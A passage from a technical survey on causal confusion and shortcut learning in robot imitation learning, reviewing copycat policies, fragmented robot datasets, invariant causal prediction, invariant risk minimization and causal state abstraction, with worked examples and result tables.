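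Spencer and colleagues concede that de Haan and colleagues are right about the cause when a confounder is hidden, since the imitator will then do badly even with infinite data. They still object that the proposed cure needs an expert available to query, but their objection overlooks the version with trial runs, which needs only the reward. It is also disputable whether the brake light example involves a hidden confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the road hazard as the hidden confounder, because the hazard makes the driver brake, which switches on the light. That model fits a hazard outside the camera's view better than a pedestrian the camera can see.

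### Repeating the last action

A single camera image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so designers often give a policy several past images as well. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can backfire. Suppose a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the last action predicts every step of the recording correctly except the one at which the car sets off, but on the road it never moves. Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the last action is easy to infer from the images.

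To detect it, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the imitator. In the simulated cheetah task, some imitators never started to run.

Their remedy removed some of the information about the previous action from the policy's features. One part of the network turns images into features, and a second part chooses an action from them. A third part, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the features, while the first part is trained to make that prediction fail. The previous action also carries useful information about the next one, so the adversary is given the correct next action too. The features then lose only the information about the previous action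 that the next action does not already provide. The method improved performance without trial runs or questions to the expert, but the designers had to know which variable to suppress, in effect filling in one entry of a relevance mask by hand. Spencer and colleagues note that in the same experiments, behaviour cloning with the improved network but no adversary often earned about as much reward as DAgger, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the original network.

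Newer policies can have the opposite fault. A *diffusion policy* starts from random numbers and refines them in steps into a short sequence of actions. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared such policies with older ones by means of a ratio:

action predictability ratio = error in predicting the expert's actions / error in predicting the policy's actions

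In both cases, a small network predicts each action from the one before. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions depend more on the previous action than the expert's do. The Hopper errors above would give a ratio of about 8, although Wen and colleagues predicted from nine actions instead of one. On three simulated tasks, older policies trained by regression scored above 1. The diffusion policies scored far below 1, with a link between successive actions about 10 to 100 times weaker than the expert's.

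Torne and colleagues therefore trained the policies to retain their past actions through *past-token prediction*, in which a policy outputs the actions it has already taken as well as those it plans to take. When the policies had to reproduce sixteen past actions, the ratio came close to the expert's, and average success on six simulated tasks improved by over 60%. Some of these tasks require memory, such as returning a block to its starting place. A mask that hid past actions, which might have helped the 2020 imitators, would have made these policies worse.

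In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) doubt that long histories are as harmful as earlier work suggested. They trained nearly 200 policies with different networks, history lengths and amounts of data. When they trained a robot arm to place a square part on a peg using 50 demonstrations, a long history lowered the success rate. With 200 demonstrations, the drop was no longer statistically significant. They suspect that some earlier failures, including those reported by Torne and colleagues, came from a poorly performing network design. They also found that some of the success credited to past-token prediction came from freezing the part of the network that processes images.

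In one of their experiments, with 50 demonstrations and a common network design, longer histories lowered both the error on held-out recordings and the success rate. De Haan and colleagues would call this a telltale sign of causal confusion, whereas Agarwal and colleagues think the policy overfitted and then suffered from covariate shift. The pattern fits both explanations, but the improvement with more data favours the second. Results from a task in which the robot had to push a block to the centre and back to its starting side also favour that explanation. With few demonstrations, the policies that managed the pushing usually remembered the correct side, and most failures came from the pushing itself. However, each result rests on a single training run, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies. *BPP*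 (2026) adds that policies can learn other irrelevant patterns from long histories besides the last action.

### Narrow and fragmented data sets

If missing data are the problem, very large data sets should help. Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot recordings, contains more than a million episodes. Yet *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that three policies trained on it all tried to pick up a can of cola when told to put a spoon on a towel. The recordings of the two tasks came from different laboratories, and the policies apparently chose the task by how the scene looked.

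Xing and colleagues blame the structure of the collection. Each laboratory filmed a few tasks in a few settings, and the settings hardly overlap. Within one laboratory's data, camera angle and task may be independent, but in the pooled data the camera angle reveals the laboratory and therefore narrows down the task. For two equally large data sets with no overlap, the strength of this link is

Ī = 4 / (D + 4)

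where Ī is the mutual information between task and camera angle, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and D is the total variety (entropy, in bits) of tasks and angles within the two data sets. If each contains one task filmed from one angle, D is 0 and Ī is 1, so the angle gives the task away completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, D is 8 and Ī falls to 1/3.

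The unscaled information is one bit in both cases, because the angle still reveals which data set a recording came from. Variety within separate data sets makes this bit a smaller part of the whole, but only overlap between the data sets can remove it. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on Ī that falls as the data sets share more tasks and angles. The data sets also need to contain the shared conditions in similar proportions. If both laboratories have red and blue rooms, but one films mostly in red and the other mostly in blue, colour still predicts the task.

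Researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on two tasks with a real arm, each filmed from a different angle. They then swapped the angles and measured how often the policy carried out the wrong task.

| Training data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success with swapped angles |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one angle each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object filmed from both angles | 0 | 0.75 |
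| Plus computer-generated views from the other angle | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object removed the shortcut even though the original two tasks each still had only one angle, so the data need not include every combination of task and angle. But when Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles in a simulation from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own angle, success under new combinations fell to zero, because the angle now identified the task exactly.

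This remedy overlaps with the causal view, because deliberately filming the third object from both sides is an intervention that sets the camera angle independently of the task. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the people who collect the data should intervene or the agent should do it later.

### More data or different data

Several 2026 studies test *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) removed the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials on a standard benchmark, and π0.5, a successor to π0, in 51.7%. The scene alone was often enough to identify the task, so a high score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a model follows instructions.

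In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) compared more data of the same kind with data of a different kind. A real robot had to put a named object into a named container. The ordinary policy learned only from successful demonstrations. The PerturBot policy also learned from more detailed instructions, relabelled pieces of random movements and failed attempts, and images with a distracting object added near the wrist camera. All policies trained for the same number of steps.

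| Demonstrations | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: took the distractor | Ordinary: lifted an empty gripper | PerturBot: success | PerturBot: took the distractor | PerturBot: lifted an empty gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 74% | 86% | 48% | 38% | 46% |
| 500 | 42% | 68% | 82% | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 80% | 96% | 14% | 18% |

Eight times as many ordinary demonstrations raised success by 18 percentage points but hardly changed the two errors. In a successful demonstration, the gripper closes on the object and then lifts it, so no number of these demonstrations shows what to do when the gripper closes on nothing. Broader data must therefore include cases where the shortcut and the correct rule lead to different actions.

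Liu and colleagues also tried a rough equivalent of a mask by removing the wrist camera, so that distractors could not fill its view. This removed both the misleading cue and the information needed for the grasp. The policy then took the distractor in only 12% of trials, but it found the instructed object in just 48%, compared with 88% for the ordinary policy.

Some evidence suggests that data are not the whole explanation. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged familiar objects and instructions in a simulator. One model, GR00T-N1.6, chose the correct object in every trial when the instruction named a position, but in only 5% when it named a colour, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In training, the word "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the model moved down even when the red object was at the top. In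 another task, training episodes began with two burgers, and the robot packed one before the fries. When a test began with a single burger, the models skipped it and went to the fries.

The paper attributes these failures partly to the design of the models. On a test of spatial questions about pictures, reducing a model from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters lowered the score from 27.5 to 6. Further training on robot and image data raised the score to 29.5, but limiting the model to one small image, as is often done on robots for speed, lowered it to 7.5. These figures come from answering questions, so they are limited as direct evidence about control. Still, more demonstrations cannot restore detail that the small image lost.

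*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies trained on the same artificially varied recordings. One was given an extra objective, meant to separate what matters for the task from the look of the scene. On unaltered scenes the two did about equally well, at 82.0% and 81.6%. When the camera, lighting, background or image noise changed, the average fell to 38.2% for the ordinary policy but only to 69.1% for the one with the extra objective. Ordinary behaviour cloning made less use of the variation in the recordings, even though it was available to both policies.

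### Uncertainty without a mask

If varied data stop a policy from relying on wall colour, they should also remove most of its uncertainty about wall colour, without anyone having to list the features that matter. In the two-feature example, the model without a mask did almost as well as the cup-only model once cup and wall varied independently.

The robot experiments support this only indirectly, because they mostly measured success and errors, not uncertainty. An ensemble trained on fragmented data could also be confidently wrong. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so every member might learn the same link between camera angle and task. The members' predictions would then agree, and outcome disagreement would not reveal the error.

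Following advice on avoiding shortcuts can also make an agent needlessly cautious. Xing and colleagues recommend holding fixed the factors that are unimportant or hard to vary, and varying the others systematically. If all the walls in the demonstrations are white, a policy cannot learn a shortcut from their colour, because the colour never varies. But the policy also learns nothing about green walls, so the members of an ensemble may disagree when one appears. A robot that should keep working in a green room needs demonstrations in rooms of several colours, with near and far cups in each.

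The bounds of Spencer and colleagues have a similar gap. The ratio C compares how often the imitator and the expert visit each state, and wall colour is part of the state. If the robot later works in a green room that the expert never entered, C is infinite and the problem counts as Hard. For Hard problems, Spencer and colleagues prescribe asking the expert, which is the needless interruption the designers wanted to avoid. C might be close to 1 if it were calculated over cup positions alone. But a designer who leaves out wall colour has decided that it doesn't matter, and so has applied a relevance mask.

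## The view that causes are what stays the same across environments

Robots at different sites encounter different walls, shelves and lighting. If cup position causes success, it should do so in the same way everywhere, whereas the link between wall colour and success may be strong at one site and weak at another. Comparing sites might therefore show which features to ignore. Researchers in this area call each data source a *training environment* and look for an *invariant predictor*, whose best form is the same in every environment. The agent does not have to intervene if conditions vary enough within its data.

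### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction (ICP). For every possible set of features, ICP tests whether the same regression predicts the outcome in all environments. It rejects a set if the best weights or the spread of the errors differ between environments by more than chance would explain. It returns only the features that appear in every set it does not reject. The reasoning is that once all the direct causes of an outcome are known, the outcome depends on them in the same way whatever else changes.

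A small example shows why the last step is necessary. Let X₁ measure how well a cup is placed, Y be the reward for the grasp, and X₂ be the brightness of a lamp that responds to the reward and appears in the recordings. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. Suppose X₁ has variance 1 at the first site and 4 at the second, and the noise in Y and in X₂ has variance 1 at both.

| Features used | Best weights, site 1 | Best weights, site 2 | Error variance, site 1 | Error variance, site 2 | Result |
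|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | Rejected |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Survives |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Survives |

The lamp belongs to one of the two surviving sets, and that set has the smaller error. Only X₁ belongs to both, so ICP returns X₁.

Peters and colleagues prove that if each test has a 5% error rate, the result has at least a 95% probability of containing no false causes. The proof assumes that the differences between environments do not act directly on the outcome, and the basic version also assumes that no hidden confounder affects it. With a single environment, the empty set passes the test, so ICP returns nothing. The same happens if the two sites differ only in the noise of the lamp, because the causes themselves have to vary for the rewards to look different. In linear models with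 normally distributed noise, a separate intervention on each feature is enough to identify all the causes, and sometimes one intervention on a single cause will do.

ICP errs by leaving out features that matter, which makes it awkward to use as a relevance mask. Its guarantee covers only the features it returns, so a feature may be missing because it is irrelevant or because the data were too uniform to show that it matters. An agent that ignored everything ICP left out could ignore a real cause and become overconfident. The method of Pfrommer and colleagues, which randomised starting states, instead errs by keeping features that don't matter.

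### Learning the features from raw data

ICP needs a short list of meaningful variables, because the number of sets to test doubles with each added variable. A camera image has thousands of pixels, none of which is a cause by itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed IRM, a method that learns the features and the predictor together.

Their main example has the same causal chain, from X₁ to Y to X₂, but the noise in Y also changes. X₁ and that noise both have variance s, and the noise in X₂ has variance 1. A regression on both features gives X₁ a weight of 1/(s+1) and X₂ a weight of s/(s+1). The weights are therefore (0.5, 0.5) at s = 1 and (0.2, 0.8) at s = 4. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both cases.

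With equal amounts of data from each site, the pooled weights approach (0.29, 0.71), so more data from the same two sites would not remove the lamp from the prediction. A lit lamp is good evidence of a reward, but switching it on by hand produces none. This differs from the cases Spencer and colleagues had in mind, where watching a feature and setting it lead to the same prediction. Training for the worst site doesn't solve the problem either. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it amounts to pooling the sites with different weights. ICP's standard test rejects even X₁ alone, because its error variance is 1 at one site and 4 at the other.

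IRM divides the predictor into two parts. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a function w turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w is the best choice for Φ in every environment

This problem has two levels, because checking one candidate Φ means finding the best w in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself, multiplies it by a number w fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

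minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ

The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. For squared error, the derivative is 2(E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]), where E is the average in the environment. If Φ = X₁, both averages equal s, so there is no penalty at either site. If Φ = 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, both averages are 1.5 at s = 1, but at s = 4 they are 5.25 and 6, so the derivative is −1.5 and the penalty is 2.25λ.

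The total error of this second predictor is 1.75, compared with 5 for X₁ alone, so λ must exceed about 1.44 before X₁ scores better. A very large λ rules out every other use of the lamp as well. For Φ = aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative is zero only if

s[(a + b)² + b² − a − 2b] + b² = 0

This can hold at two different values of s only if b = 0, and then a is either 0 or 1. With a = 0, the model predicts nothing and has twice the error it has with a = 1, so IRMv1 selects X₁.

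Unlike ICP, IRM looks for the invariant predictor with the smallest error and doesn't compare the surviving sets. At the two sites in the table, it would keep the lamp because the weights (0.5, 0.5) are best at both. To drop the lamp, IRM needs environments in which the link between the lamp and the reward changes.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task was to classify each digit as 0–4 or 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels were wrong. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

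| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A predictor that ignores colour cannot exceed 75%, so IRMv1 came fairly close even though nobody specified which feature to drop. But the comparison makes IRMv1 look somewhat better than it is. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which an agent would not know in advance.

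### How the method fails

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, each input mixes invariant features with d spurious ones, whose relation to the label changes between environments. If the mixing is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d environments, apart from rare coincidences. With d or fewer, some combination of the spurious features usually has the same best weight in every environment. A predictor that uses this combination satisfies IRM's condition and has a smaller error than the right one, so IRM selects it.

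The lamp example has only one spurious feature, so its two environments are just enough. Camera images could easily contain a hundred such features, including shadows, textures and reflections, but few robots have data from more than a hundred sites.

Nonlinear predictors can fail even more badly. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct one that uses only the invariant features for inputs close to the training environments, and all the features for any other input. Almost no training inputs are in the second group, so the penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, almost all inputs are in that group, and the predictor behaves as if it came from ordinary training. If the spurious correlations are reversed there, it is almost always wrong. A robot with such a predictor would ignore wall colour in familiar rooms and rely on it in unfamiliar ones, where it needs the mask. They prove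 that this predictor exists and scores well, but not that training a neural network would produce it.

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that occurs with only two features and a label, each either +1 or −1. The first feature agrees with the label in 90% of cases in every environment. The second agrees in 80% of cases in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test environment. The table compares the original two-level IRM with the practical form when its penalty must be exactly zero.

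| Method | Prediction, both features +1 | Prediction, only the first +1 | Loss, first training environment | Loss, second training environment | Loss, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Two-level IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical form relies on the spurious feature more than ordinary training does. Its penalty depends on only one average per environment, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the first environment, the true average label is 0.95 when both features are +1 and 0.38 when only the first is. The practical form's predictions are a little too high in one case and too low in the other, yet the penalty is zero. The same cancellation occurs at every rate of agreement, so adding environments similar to these two would not change the result. But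 when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, the practical form did about as well as ordinary training.

The strict form is also sensitive to sampling error. In another example with three environments, Kamath and colleagues changed each rate by at most half a percentage point, as a finite sample might. The only invariant predictor the strict form could then find always predicted 0. A softer penalty tolerates such noise, but they knew of no principled way to choose λ.

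Even the two-level version can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues give a case in which either of two features alone gives an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both. IRM selects the predictor with the smaller training error, which may do worse in other environments. ICP's last step would keep neither feature, since neither belongs to both invariant sets.

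### Replies and newer tests

Kamath and colleagues reply that the nonlinear failure in Rosenfeld's construction depends on training environments that barely overlap, so that a predictor can memorise each of them. They cite *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), which compares how much data IRM and ordinary training need and argues that IRM has an advantage only when the environments overlap substantially. They also show that if the inputs take finitely many values and the environments vary smoothly (in a strict mathematical sense) with some underlying quantity, two environments are almost always enough for two-level IRM to find the relations that hold in every environment.

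Another reply is that the practical shortcut is at fault. In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, Bae, Choi and Lee (2021) keep the two levels of optimization. They adjust the predictor to one environment, measure its error in the others, and change the starting parameters to reduce that error. An extra term keeps the errors similar across environments. They report better results than IRMv1 and its other variants on new environments, including cases with little data.

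These repairs have not clearly made IRM better than careful ordinary training. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) report in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* that no approximation of IRM had generally outperformed such training. On Coloured MNIST, the variants gained accuracy in the new environment only by losing it in the training environments. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because colour does help to predict the training labels.

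*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends IRM to unlabelled data. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) makes a larger change: it does without separate environments and uses only the order in which the data were collected. An encoder turns each input into features, and a detector checks whether these drift over time. The detector ranks each item's distance from its nearest neighbour against the distances of earlier items. If conditions are stable, this rank is uniformly random. A simulated gambler bets that it isn't, so the gambler's capital grows when conditions change. Training penalises this capital as well as the prediction error, which pushes the encoder towards features that don't drift.

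On a version of Coloured MNIST, Majumdar's method was about as accurate as IRM, although only IRM had been told when the change occurred. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a red block into a bowl. The 300 demonstrations used three slightly different combinations of table and bowl colours, and the test used a much greener combination. Ordinary behaviour cloning got much worse, while Majumdar's method remained reliable. Majumdar applied it only to the network that chose where to put the block, because the network that located the block was unaffected.

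This result is encouraging for the wall-colour problem, but it comes from one simulated task. The table and bowl varied only in blue and green, and Majumdar warns that features which ignore those changes may still respond to red. The method may also discard too much. If people film low shelves in spring and high ones in autumn, cup position drifts as well, and drift-free features would have to omit it. Majumdar acknowledges that in such cases an invariant rule may exist even though no useful features are free of drift.

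A related idea worked on a larger scale in 2026, when Kim and colleagues added a training objective that made a robot policy less sensitive to how the scene looks. Their result doesn't show that IRM's penalty works, because the penalty uses varied data differently.

### Where an agent's environments could come from

Arjovsky and colleagues observe that researchers often shuffle their data, which destroys the information needed to tell environments apart. Records of the site, date, camera and operator would preserve it. Dividing one data set at random doesn't help, because both halves follow the same distribution. In the dialogue that ends their paper, one character suggests treating the episodes of a reinforcement learning agent as environments. That would work only if conditions differed between episodes, since a hundred episodes in the same white room are little better than random parts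 of one data set.

Peters and colleagues allow almost any grouping of the data into environments that the outcome does not affect. The environments may come from deliberate interventions, unknown disturbances or a change of season, and nobody needs to know which variables changed. If a group accidentally mixes two conditions, the guarantee still holds, although ICP may find fewer causes. A robot's designers could also split a single data set by something fixed before each attempt, such as the arm's starting position, but not by whether the grasp succeeded or by anything that success influenced, such as where the cup ended up.

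In both rooms where the cup robot trained, cup position alone and wall colour alone explain the rewards equally well, so ICP returns neither. A third room with white walls and a high shelf would let ICP distinguish them, because grasps would fail there despite the white walls.

Pooled robot data have a similar weakness. Xing and colleagues found that tasks and settings hardly overlap between the laboratories behind Open X-Embodiment, which makes the laboratories less suitable as ready-made environments than they appear. Invariance methods therefore also need some of the broader data that the previous view calls for. They can add a way to discount a feature like the lamp, whose correlation with the outcome remains however much data is pooled.

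### What invariance does for uncertainty

An invariant predictor can be less certain than an ordinary one in familiar conditions. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, the regression on both features has an error variance of s/(s+1), which is 0.8 at s = 4, while the regression on X₁ alone has an error variance of 4. The error grows because the predictor can no longer use the lamp to estimate the noise in Y. If the penalty in pessimistic planning counts all prediction error, removing the lamp would make the agent more cautious. If it counts only epistemic uncertainty, the extra noise doesn't make the agent more cautious, and the agent also stops reacting to an unusually bright lamp.

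Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, connect invariance to calibration. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, of the grasps it gives a 90% chance of success, 90% succeed. In the paper's own example, a classifier gives some patients a 90% chance of being ill. If 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals.

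Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant across them, and that a simple adjustment makes any invariant classifier calibrated without increasing its squared error. The calibration condition applies separately to each predicted value, so errors cannot cancel as they do in IRM's penalty. In Kamath's example, the practical form of IRM predicts 0.29 whenever only the first feature is +1, but the true average is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other. A calibration check would detect this mismatch. Wald and colleagues report that training for calibration finds the right predictor in that example.

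They also report better accuracy in new environments on four realistic data sets. A model that always predicts the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated in a single environment, so training has to reward accuracy too. The number of environments required remains a problem. In one of their linear models, the proof that calibration removes all spurious features requires more than twice as many environments as spurious features.

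Yoshida and Naganuma used the same connection to measure how invariant the IRM variants are. A model that is equally overconfident in every environment also counts as invariant, although in their experiments models with consistent calibration were usually well calibrated too. The variant with the most consistent calibration also compresses its features. Variants with similar accuracy in new environments differed considerably in calibration, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an agent can trust its own probabilities.

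Calibration is practical for a robot because engineers can check it site by site from ordinary records. But calibration describes total uncertainty and doesn't separate ignorance from randomness. Good calibration at ten sites with white or blue walls also doesn't guarantee good calibration at a site with green walls.

Bayesian versions of IRM represent ignorance more directly. Yoshida and Naganuma describe one, BIRM, that replaces the single best predictor for each environment with a probability distribution over predictors, because IRMv1 can overfit when data are scarce. If the features are invariant, these distributions should agree. However, they are conditional on the chosen features. If the features omit wall colour, the distribution can become narrow whether or not the omission was right, as happened with the cup-only model. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023), which deals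 with environments that arrive one after another, places distributions over both the features and the predictor, so in principle it can also represent doubt about the mask.

Such doubt is worth keeping because a mask is hard to check. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016), a published comment on ICP, points out that the data at hand rarely show whether a method has found the right causes. ICP can already express this doubt, because it produces a range of possible weights as well as a list of causes. It gets the range by combining the confidence intervals from every set of features that passed its tests. With tests at the 5% level and 95% intervals, the combined range contains the true weights with at least 90% probability, under the same assumptions as before.

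An agent could use that range as its measure of uncertainty instead of committing to one mask. After training in the two original rooms, the range would include both cup-only and wall-only weights, so the predicted rewards for a near cup in a blue room would be as far apart as 1 and −1. After enough attempts in the third room, only weights close to 1 for the cup and 0 for the wall would remain, and the robot could reach for the cup.

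## The view that the agent should keep only what affects reward

An agent can find out that wall colour is irrelevant by comparing environments. *State abstraction* starts from the task instead, and lets the agent drop wall colour if no present or future reward depends on it. An abstraction that simply keeps some variables and drops the others is called a relevance mask.

*Bisimulation* is an exact standard for abstractions. It sorts states into groups, and two states s₁ and s₂ may share a group only if, for every action a and every group G,

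R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a)

Here R is the expected reward and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to group G. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, give the example of a robot that washes dishes. Two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper belong to the same group, because the wallpaper affects neither the reward nor what happens to the dishes. A robot that predicts groups therefore makes the same predictions when the wallpaper changes.

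### Why the direct causes of reward are not enough

The condition on reward alone would keep only the causal parents of reward. The condition on next states also brings in whatever affects those parents later. Suppose that the robot's cups now arrive on a conveyor belt:

belt speed now → cup position next → reward next

wall colour now → wall colour next

A robot arm can reach 50 cm, and a cup sits 40 cm away on a belt that is either still or carries the cup 30 cm farther at each step. The grasp is the robot's action, so the cup's position is the only state variable that directly affects reward. An immediate grasp earns a reward of 1 in both cases. If the robot first spends a step opening its gripper, the grasp earns 1 on a still belt but 0 on a moving one, because the cup is then 70 cm away.

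A model that doesn't include belt speed can't distinguish these cases. If the belt moved in half of the training cases, every member of an ensemble will learn to predict 0.5 for the delayed grasp. Their disagreement about the outcome then falls to zero, and the remaining uncertainty looks aleatoric, although measuring the belt's speed would remove it. An agent that penalises only epistemic uncertainty would then have no reason to be cautious.

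The mask therefore has to keep everything that affects reward, however many steps the effect takes. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with CartPole, a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the present reward, but predicting the *return*, the total reward still to come, also requires their velocities.

### From invariance to abstraction

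Zhang and colleagues prove a general result for *block MDPs*. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. In a block MDP, the agent's observations are produced by hidden states. There are fewer hidden states than possible observations, and each observation can come from only one of them. The environments share the same hidden states, dynamics and rewards, but may look different, as a room does when the lighting changes.

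The theorem assumes this block structure. It also assumes that variables affect one another only from one time step to the next, and that each environment corresponds to an intervention on a single observed variable. Under these conditions, a mask that keeps the variables in the reward function and all their ancestors in the causal graph gives a bisimulation in every environment.

To find those variables in linear problems, Zhang and colleagues run invariant causal prediction (ICP) repeatedly. They start with reward as the outcome, then treat each variable that ICP returns as a new outcome, and continue until nothing new appears. With 20 variables and an overall error rate of 5%, each run gets an error rate of 0.25%. Like ICP, the procedure tends to leave out causes when the data are too uniform, and one omission can lead to others. If ICP misses cup position, the procedure never looks for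 the causes of cup position, so it may miss belt speed as well.

Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on a system of three variables, in which x₃ was a noisy copy of the previous x₂ and had no effect on anything else. After training in three environments, the procedure kept only x₁ and x₂. They then set x₃ to new values. This did not affect the predictor without x₃, but an ordinary regression had given x₃ some weight, so its error grew with the size of the change.

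A further result bears directly on harmless novelty. If a world model makes its predictions from the abstract state, then

expected error in a new environment ≤ δ + 2LW

where δ limits the model's error in the original environment, L limits how sharply the dynamics change with the abstract state, and W is a distance between the abstract states that occur in the two environments. Repainting a room leaves W at zero if the abstraction ignores colour. The ratio C in the bounds of Spencer and colleagues became infinite in a green room because it compared full states, and this bound avoids that problem. However, it requires an abstraction that really is a bisimulation, and Zhang and colleagues concede that its conditions are difficult to guarantee in practice.

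Camera images are harder to handle because there is no list of variables to choose from. Zhang and colleagues train an encoder to predict reward and dynamics, and a second network to identify the environment from the encoded features. They also train the encoder to make the second network fail. They trained on a simulated running robot with two background colours and tested on two others. The resulting model predicted better than one trained on the pooled data and better than invariant risk minimization, which they found very sensitive to tuning. As with Majumdar's method, though, features that don't vary with the training colours may still change with a new one.

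A single image may also fail to identify the state: a photograph of a belt doesn't show its speed. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, instead group histories of observations and actions that lead to the same predictions about the future. These predictions cover everything the agent will observe, so histories with different permanent wallpaper would stay in different groups unless the wallpaper were removed from the observations.

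### Two rules for what to drop

An abstraction built around one reward may be useless for the next task. If a robot learns to open door A, its abstraction may leave out door B. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a method, CDL, that selects variables without using reward. CDL keeps every variable that the agent's actions can affect, directly or indirectly, and every variable that influences those. It drops the rest, such as a clock on the wall.

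This rule fails when something outside the agent's control determines what the agent should do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CDL can't handle a task that rewards opening a door only when the clock shows 1 pm, but they expect such tasks to be fairly uncommon. In a follow-up paper, *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) take the problem more seriously. They point out that CDL would make a self-driving car ignore traffic lights, because the car can't change them. Their method, Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), reuses one causal model of the dynamics for all tasks and adds a causal model of reward for each task. It then keeps the parents of reward and everything upstream of them, in line with the block MDP theorem.

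The table applies both rules to the cup robot, with a warning light that makes any grasp worthless while it is on.

| Variable | CDL | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the cup to grasp | Keeps | Keeps |
| Belt speed | Keeps | Keeps |
| Position of another movable cup, irrelevant to the task | Keeps | Drops |
| Warning light | Drops | Keeps |
| Wall colour | Drops | Drops |

Both methods decide whether an arrow runs from x to y by checking how much worse the prediction of y becomes without x:

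I = E[ log( p(y | all variables) / p(y | all variables except x) ) ] ≥ ε

Here y is the next value of a variable in the dynamics, or the reward in CBM's reward model. I is the conditional mutual information, and the designers choose the threshold ε. If the belt moves half of the time, a model that includes belt speed predicts the cup's next position with probability 1, and a model without it does so with probability 1/2, so I is one bit. Wall colour adds no information, so its score is zero. Like de Haan and colleagues' method, both methods need less training because they use networks in which any chosen input can be hidden.

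The threshold can remove a rare cause. If the belt moves in only 1% of cases, belt speed scores about 0.08 bits, and a threshold of 0.1 bits would delete its arrow even though the robot misses the cup whenever the belt moves.

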